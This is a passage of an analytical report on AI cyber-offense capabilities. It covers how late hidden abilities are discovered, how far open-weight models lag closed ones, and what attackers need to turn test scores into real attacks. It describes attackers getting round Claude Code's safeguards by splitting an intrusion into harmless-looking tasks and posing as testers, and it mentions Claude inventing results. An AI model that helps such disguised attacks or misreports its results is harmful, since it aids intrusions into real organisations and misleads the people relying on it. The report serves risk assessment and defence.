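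The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly from freely available security tools. The framework divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators pretended to be security testers. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a case Anthropic had identified in June, people directed the operation much more closely.

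Anthropic does not name the model version, so the delay since the model's release is unknown. Claude Code first became available in February 2025, at most seven months before the operation. Anthropic told affected organisations and the authorities during its investigation, but the public did not learn of the campaign until November. The warning interval for everyone else was therefore about −2 months or less.

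These figures come from Anthropic, the only party with full records of how the group used Claude. The company acknowledges that Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. The operation is good evidence that attackers could automate much of an intrusion with a model already on sale, but weaker evidence that they could do so reliably, because only a few of the attacks succeeded.

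### Retests of vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented several old vulnerabilities the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code that contained some of these flaws. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD. One fully explained a harder flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

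That model was GPT-OSS-120b, which OpenAI had released for download in August 2025. Taken at face value, the result means an ability Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release had been freely available for eight months.

But the task was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. Fort isolated the relevant piece of code and sometimes added hints about what to look for, so the models did not have to search an entire operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this criticism. Fort concedes that the results are an upper limit on what the models could do alone, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search for them.

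A further test weakens the result for most of the models. At a reader's suggestion, Fort showed seven of them the FreeBSD code with the flaw repaired. In 13 of 19 runs, they wrongly reported that it was still vulnerable. A model that flags most code as vulnerable will also flag code with a real flaw, so catching the flaw is weak evidence that it can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

If one function in a thousand is vulnerable and the model gives false alarms at this rate, someone would have to reject more than 600 false reports for each real find. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed version and may be harder to judge than ordinary code.

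GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired code correctly in all three runs. That result and the model's explanation of the OpenBSD flaw are better evidence of real ability. But the OpenBSD result came from a single run, and the model failed an exercise that Fort considered trivial for a junior security analyst.

The models also had more difficulty with exploitation. Fort asked them how to get past an obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome when it attacked FreeBSD. None found the same solution. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test.

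Fort has a commercial interest in the comparison because he founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. His main argument is that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE's discoveries support this argument better than the retest does. In April 2026, FreeBSD credited AISLE with three vulnerabilities that the company's system found without anyone isolating them first. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so these discoveries do not show what small open-weight models can do.

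Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) describes a retest with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two closed models already on sale. The researchers ran them in a publicly available coding agent, with many parallel attempts and a second pass to filter out weak findings. They concluded that the main building blocks were accessible to anyone, but that using them reliably was still difficult. They worked from vulnerabilities that were already public, so they knew there was something to find.

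### Why biology is harder to assess

A late discovery is easiest to establish when the same model scores low at release and higher later. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several developers' tests of whether their models could help novices in biology were inconclusive, so those developers had no low score to compare with later results. If their models were later shown to help novices, the finding would confirm a suspicion rather than overturn a negative result.

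Testing for a biological ability takes much longer than testing for a hacking ability. A hacking team can rerun a test overnight, but a laboratory uplift trial needs participants, equipment and weeks of supervised work. The two trials that CSIS describes tested different skills, so the difference between their results is not evidence that anyone missed an ability. The delays in discovering arithmetic and hacking abilities provide little basis for predicting how long a biological ability might go unnoticed.

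### The attempts that nobody reports

A list of abilities discovered after release cannot show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose 100 teams try new prompts and scaffolds on existing models, and only the five that see a large improvement publish. A reader who doesn't know about the other 95 might conclude that most models have major undiscovered abilities.

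Researchers also choose which tests to revisit. Turtayev and colleagues set out to improve on a published result that they considered too low, as Glazunov and Brand had done. Low scores from restrictive tests leave the most room for improvement, so the gains in these studies are probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen tests.

The studies report some of their own failures, which gives a partial count. On MultiArith, the step-by-step phrase raised the scores of only four of 15 models by more than a percentage point. Three were versions of the largest GPT-3, and the fourth was PaLM, a still larger Google model. Only one of ten models could exploit the published vulnerabilities, and one of three worked with the team scaffold. Palisade also tried a more elaborate method that explored several possible actions at once, but it did no better than the simpler agent.

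These counts suggest that late discoveries are more common in the strongest models of their time, so developers have the most reason to keep testing their newest models after release. The failures are also evidence against a single scaffold suddenly making every old model dangerous.

The documented cases may also leave out some discoveries. Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely publish a method that works, and the espionage campaign became public only because Anthropic detected it. Researchers also tend to move on to newer models, so some abilities of older ones may never be discovered.

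Poor records may also make it hard to tell whether a higher score in a later study means that researchers found an ability earlier tests missed or that they used a better model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined stated when the tests took place. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models.

### How long the discoveries took

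Each delay in the table is the time from a model's release to the later result or its publication. Where the exact model version is unknown, the delay is an upper limit.

| Reported by | Model and release | Earlier or simpler result | Later result | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.3% on arithmetic | 19.0% | 24 months | unnoticed |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 50% of hacking exercises | 92% | 4 months | unnoticed |
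| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4, November 2023 or later | practice exercises only | 87% of real vulnerabilities with descriptions, 7% without | at most 5 months | unnoticed |
| Calif | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | no score for this task | working exploit | just under 2 months | probably unnoticed |
| Fort | GPT-OSS-120b, August 2025 | no score for this task | explained a hard flaw in isolated code | 8 months | unnoticed, with hints |
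| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.05 on simpler memory tests | 1.00 | 7 months | mainly supplied |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4, January 2024 version | about 21% with one agent | 42% with a team | 5 months | supplied |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, February 2025 | people directed attacks closely | AI did 80–90% of tactical work | at most 7 months | supplied |

Seven of the eight delays are eight months or less, but recent models have not been available long enough for their longest delays to appear. Anything discovered about Claude Opus 4.6 by early December 2026, for example, would have a delay of ten months at most. These cases therefore don't show that people now find most hidden abilities within eight months.

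The two-year delay in discovering what GPT-3 could do may be unusual. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so a single phrase in a prompt is less likely to reveal so much again. New scaffolds could still reveal unexpected abilities, because developers cannot test a model with software that nobody has written yet.

The table can't be used to estimate a typical value for *e* or the probability that a new model has a dangerous ability its testers missed. It does show that useful hacking abilities have been discovered months after release, and that attackers used at least one of them before the public knew about it. Delays of four to eight months are about as long as AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, so if defenders learn of an ability six months after a closed model's release, an open-weight model with the same ability may already be available or only weeks away.

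## How soon openly downloadable models catch up

Once a closed model is on sale, much of defenders' remaining warning comes from the open-weight lag, *L*. GPT-2 is an early example. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but kept back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The lag was just over six months. OpenAI published its own weights in November.

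Gokaslan and Cohen copied GPT-2 as closely as they could, so it was obvious which model to compare theirs with. Today's open-weight developers design their own models, so researchers have to work out which closed model each one matches.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests. For each open-weight model, they find the earliest closed model that scored as well and count the months between the two release dates.

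Open and closed models seldom have exactly the same score, so the estimated lag can depend heavily on which closed model is treated as the open model's equal. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if its equal is Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight months behind if its equal is GPT-5. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which includes both of the other scores, so the index cannot show which comparison is right.

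The result also depends on whether researchers start from the open-weight model or from the ability. Suppose a new open-weight model appears every four months and always matches the closed models of exactly four months earlier. Comparing models on release day gives a lag of four months. But if a closed model first shows an ability one day too late for one open-weight release to match it, no open-weight model will have that ability until the next release, almost eight months after it first appeared. The average wait across all abilities is six months. Defenders need to know this wait, but most published figures give the release-day lag.

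### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI measured the lag in hacking for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April 2026 and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June. Each may have been the most capable open-weight hacking model when it came out. AISI gave every model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared average success rates.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. Import AI (2026) puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. AISI considered V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 based on the same results, so V4-Pro could lag by as much as eight and a half months.

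Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a small budget might have hidden part of the closed models' lead. AISI also ran all 96 of its tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the cyber range with 32 steps. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two, while V4-Pro was further behind on this range.

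AISI gives the range less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill to carry out the next step of the attack, or it may lose track of a long plan, in which case a better scaffold might let it continue.

In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. An American test is consistent with that older range. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, solved 40% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, while Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, had solved 47%.

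Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' own prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could give V4-Pro about 45 times as many attempts as Opus 4.5, but extra attempts don't help on a task the model can never do. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

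AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities, so it thinks its method slightly understates what they can do. It also warns against applying the result beyond hacking.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI, the American institute, got almost the same result for GLM-5.2 using different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a lag of just over four months. In overall ability, it puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

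CAISI combines tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))**

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance. This method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but it has to assume that a single number describes a model's hacking ability.

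The same assessment shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI tested the model on its private benchmark PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6, a lag of more than four months.

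| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school mathematics (public) | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (public) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing software (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| Writing exploits (public) | 21% | 38% | 41% |

The two older tests at the top of the table no longer separate the models, because all three answer almost everything correctly. Anyone who relied on them would conclude that open-weight models had caught up.

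Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best American models. In the joint British and American assessment, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, according to NIST. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The Decoder reported that on ExploitBench the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

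NIST's summary doesn't give a lag in months, and different parts of the evidence suggest different lags. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so by this measure the lag was under four months. But AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so Kimi K3 was still much less reliable. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

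### The match with Claude Mythos 5

In December, AISI reported that an open-weight model had matched the best closed models of June 2026. It compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges that have stronger security than "The Last Ones".

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three test ranges. "Doing Life" imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. "Doing Life Advanced" is harder because the model starts outside the network, without a password, and can reach only one vulnerable website. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in.

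| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; step 20 on average | 2 of 10 succeeded; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 succeeded | none succeeded; step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | none of 12 succeeded | none of 12 succeeded |

Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost around $42. AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi never refused.

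Faisal counts four and a half months between the two models. *L* is just under five months if measured to early November, when the weights were published.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so AISI could have missed a modest difference between the models. The comparison also includes only one closed model. Under this method, the lag should be measured from the earliest closed model with an equal score, so if Mythos Preview could have done as well in April, the lag was about seven months.

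GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. As of early December, the best open-weight model AISI had tested still could not solve it, so the lag on this range was already more than three months and its final length was unknown.

### General ability and Epoch AI's cyber index

Estimates of the lag tend to be shorter for general ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months on its general index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month difference could easily be due to the timing of a few releases.

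These averages cover short periods. Epoch AI also found that since 2023, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Some of the Chinese models were closed, so this comparison does not measure *L*. But most leading open-weight models now come from China, and the wide range is a reason to be careful with any average taken over half a year.

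The measured lag also depends on which open-weight model researchers choose. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general benchmarks and that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Only the most capable open-weight model matters for the warning interval, because attackers can choose whichever model they like.

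Epoch AI's hacking index shows a longer lag than its general index. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the hacking index that autumn. Barry describes the matching closed models as that much "earlier", which could mean earlier than GLM-5.3's release. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months before. If the lag is counted from that date, the matching closed models date from late March or April.

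The difference is about two months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, when the model was already in use. If Epoch AI counted from October, GLM-5.3 was at most about five months behind at its release, which agrees well with AISI's results. The newsletter's wording makes this the more likely reading but does not prove it.

The longest estimates come from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed each score to when the first open-weight model did. For example, when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview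 had first reached 4.3 months earlier. The gap was smallest around then and has grown since, whereas AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and 2026.

The table collects the estimates for particular models.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | a 32-step attack | almost 7 months |
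| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | attacks on three better-secured networks | almost 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | just over 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | 6 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | time horizon for hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months, probably counted from October |

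### Why the estimates differ

The questions in public benchmarks, and often the answers, are online, so developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. They can also keep adjusting a model until its public scores look good. Both closed and open developers have reasons to do this, but smaller companies may depend more on published scores to attract users. This would explain why GLM-5.2 looked so much better on the public software test than on CAISI's private one, and why the 17 benchmarks gave longer lags when the questions were private. Attackers cannot choose familiar problems, so private tests are probably the better guide to *L*.

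Cloutier and colleagues argue against measuring the gap over several years with a single set of tests, because each test is informative only for a limited period. A test becomes too easy for closed models first, and open-weight models then catch up on it while the closed ones improve at things it does not measure. The mathematics scores in CAISI's assessment show the end of this process, when open-weight models have caught up on the test.

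Openly downloadable models seem to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on the range. In a long attack, one bad decision can undo hours of work, so a small difference in reliability at each step makes a large difference to the result. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 98% of the time completes the whole sequence 52% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 19% of the time.

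Exploit writing may be a special case. The Decoder's report on Kimi K3 suggests that the model's poor results could be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A model trained on a closed model's answers can pick up general programming skill. But closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their answers contain less about exploits, and the new model could end up weaker in hacking than in ordinary programming. This explanation is plausible, but the test scores alone cannot confirm it.

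The measured lag also depends on how researchers treat unreleased and restricted models. *L* excludes the time a company keeps a finished model to itself, because the formula counts that time in *g*. For a model like Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations in April, researchers have to decide whether to measure the lag from that date or from a later public release. An index that includes only models on general sale will show a shorter lag.

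Weak elicitation can make open-weight models look further behind than they are. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. Some testers use outside hosting companies for open-weight models to keep private questions from reaching the developer, but these companies can run a model badly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

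When testers compare closed models with open-weight ones, they usually switch off at least some of the closed models' safeguards. The scores therefore reflect abilities that ordinary customers may not be able to use. A criminal who cannot get around the safeguards may find an open-weight model more useful than a closed one that scores higher.

### How much hardware attackers need

The most capable open-weight models have become larger, which makes them harder to run. Kimi K2 had about 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. Organised attackers can still rent the specialised chips that such a model needs.

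The hardware needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. In Epoch AI's figures from October 2025, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.1. Google's Gemma 2 27B, published a year later, scored 122.9 and used about a tenth of the training computation. Its 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3 has, take up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, so the model fits on a single high-end gaming card.

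More recent models show a similar delay. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2026, close to the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025 (144.7) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). So a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card was roughly 7 to 10 months behind closed models with similar scores. These figures have wide margins of error, and small models may do worse in long attacks than their general scores suggest. *L* is therefore probably several months longer for an amateur with a single computer than for a group that can rent a server, and the amateur has less to spend on elicitation to make up the difference.

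### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

An open-weight developer cannot rely on monitoring after release, but it can try to make the model less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

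Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Its test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choosing. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

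The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. That improvement took Moonshot just over three months, so the removal set the model back about two weeks. On a scale like CAISI's, which uses odds instead of percentages, the setback is closer to a month.

Even this may overstate what Moonshot measured. The published scores are exactly what a 21-task test would produce if the version with the full data solved 19 tasks, the released version solved 17 and Kimi K3 solved 7. If the test was that small, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks, and chance could easily account for the difference.

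The result suggests that much of a model's ability to write exploits comes from learning to program well, which no developer wants to remove. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on hacking material. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the filtered model. Moonshot's filtering therefore did little to delay when attackers could download this level of ability.

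Maier values the comparison because developers rarely publish results with and without such data. But 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download, and AISI's December tests showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack a basic company network from start to finish. Those tests did not cover exploit writing, so they can't be used to check Moonshot's figures.

Moonshot's stated policy could affect *L* more than the data removal. According to Maier, the company does not want its open releases to extend the limits of hacking ability, and says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed such a rule, *L* could not fall below about three months. But the rule is voluntary, and Moonshot judged its own compliance with a test that outsiders cannot check.

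### Why the last lag does not predict the next

In July, AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those advances. A lag measured this way shows how quickly open developers matched earlier progress, and later advances may be harder or easier to match.

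If open-weight models had kept to their earlier lag of four to seven months, they would have reached the April level between August and November. At the end of July, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete "The Last Ones", but could not run its own code in any of the ExploitBench cases. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a model from June on AISI's ranges. The earlier lag was a fairly good guide, but AISI could not have known that in July. It now considers that the gap has "broadly held", while the abilities that open-weight models gain after that delay have become much greater.

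An average of past lags also leaves out any advance that open models have not yet matched. If open developers need a year to match a large advance by closed models, that lag will not raise the published average until the year is over.

The lag depends partly on what a few companies and governments do. A leading open-weight developer could decide to keep its next model closed. Access to computing power may also change. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Tighter chip controls or better protection against distillation could lengthen the lag. A new training method that works well on modest hardware would shorten it.

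### A range for L

For hacking, the best estimate of *L* is four to seven months, most likely five or six. Two institutes using different tests put GLM-5.2 just over four months behind on hacking overall, while on AISI's range it was almost seven months behind. The estimates for GLM-5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fall between these.

Five or six months is slightly longer than the typical release-day lag of about five months. From April to November 2026, a stronger open-weight hacking model appeared every one to three months, so when one release fell just short of an ability, the next usually came a month or so later.

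A range of 3 to 10 months is a safer estimate of how long open-weight models will take to match the next large advance by a closed model. The lower end reflects how closely open-weight models followed closed ones on Epoch AI's general index in 2025, and the upper end is the longest lag AISI measured that year. None of these studies measured the lag for biology. The general index suggests a lag of about four months for written knowledge, but the private benchmarks suggest the real lag may be twice as long.

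GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match its hacking ability between early January and early April 2027, so the estimate can be checked then.

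## From a test score to an ability someone can use

Each month an attacker needs to turn a model into a working attack adds a month to *u*, and so to the warning interval. If *u* is usually long, as the fourth premise assumes, the danger is further off than it looks from the dates of tests and releases.

An ability is usable once six conditions hold:

1. The attacker has access to the model and can keep using it.
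2. The attacker can afford enough runs.
3. Someone in the group can set the model up and direct it.
4. The model gets through every step of the task, or is cheap enough to try again.
5. The attacker has targets or, in biology, materials and a laboratory.
6. The attack still works when defenders react.

An attacker can work on several of these at once, so *u* is closer to the time the slowest one takes than to the total. A professional criminal group may already have met all but the first when a new model comes out. A novice who wants to make a virus can download a model in an afternoon but may then spend years on the laboratory work.

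### Access and cost

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, whereas an attacker using a closed model has to keep getting past its safeguards. Astra reached a 91.5% refusal rate in jailbreak tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who reworded a forbidden request 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance is probably lower, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them more broadly. A long attack also needs many answers, so getting one would achieve little.

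Hackers can usually afford the computation, as the $42 runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, but searching for new vulnerabilities on a large scale costs more. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 with 27 million. AISI recently paid about $2.30 per million tokens for one of the strongest hacking models. At that rate, 27 million tokens would cost about $60, and an organised group could afford ten times as much, though Johnson doubts that many organisations could pay for such research.

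### Skill and reliability

Running a hacking agent used to require someone who could write scripts. According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, Claude Code can now write and run those scripts on demand. Installing Claude Code may still put off people without a technical background, but a chatbot can help them do it. RAND also observed one model building on another's progress against the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker may therefore get a head start on a system whose owner has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier break-in.

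Reliability has improved quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in long tasks as a weakness of leading systems. By August, cheaper models such as GLM-5.2 could mostly finish moderately complex hacking tasks that models of their class had failed six months earlier, according to tests by the security company XBOW. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that an open-weight model given a long task half a year before would "just get lost". Because these models cost little to run, users can now give them more time, and sometimes get better results than with a stronger model. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5.

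High scores on old problems can still exaggerate what a model will do on new ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent vulnerabilities. The lower score better indicates how much the model would help an attacker break into up-to-date software. Most attackers don't need that ability, because many organisations run software with flaws that have been public for months.

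### What early cyber ranges lacked

Evaluators have found it harder to test whether an attack would still work if defenders responded. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version then completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, also in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

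Like "The Last Ones", Cooling Tower had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI acknowledges that both also lacked the defensive software companies often use. A model on such a range can try one noisy method after another until something works, while the first attempt on a monitored network might lead someone to disconnect the machine.

The security company Irregular tested the ability to avoid detection separately from the ability to break in. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's new model succeeded in 100% of the short network attacks and 100% of the tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's evasion score was 52%, barely above Sol's 51%.

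Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts had obtained working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and the experts may have guided the model more. Either way, a skilled operator who chooses the target well can probably do more with Astra than Irregular's result suggests.

### Zero Energy

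Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, partly answers the objection that the early ranges were too easy. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines watches for attacks.

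The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but without a network account. They had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave them only this objective and had not planted a route for them to find.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
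| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be very high for an attack of this length. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

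How the models succeeded also matters for *u*. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A scaffold of ready-made hacking tools used to be one advantage a skilled group had over a novice, but these models supplied some of those tools themselves.

Several features of the range still made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company:

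- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections for login details and other sensitive data, because they did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first.

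The lack of a response team is probably the most important of these. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice and cut it off. An attacker facing such a team would have to evade detection, and Irregular found almost no progress in evasion. But the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took almost three times as long, so the time to respond is shrinking. Many organisations also have nobody watching at night.

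Other artificial features may have made the range harder than a real network. It was small, with no real users who might reuse a password and no forgotten old systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the testing incidents of summer 2026, models mostly got into real companies by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The range also used none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on, so the result is little evidence about attacks on those. Testing on a live network avoids some of these problems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines.

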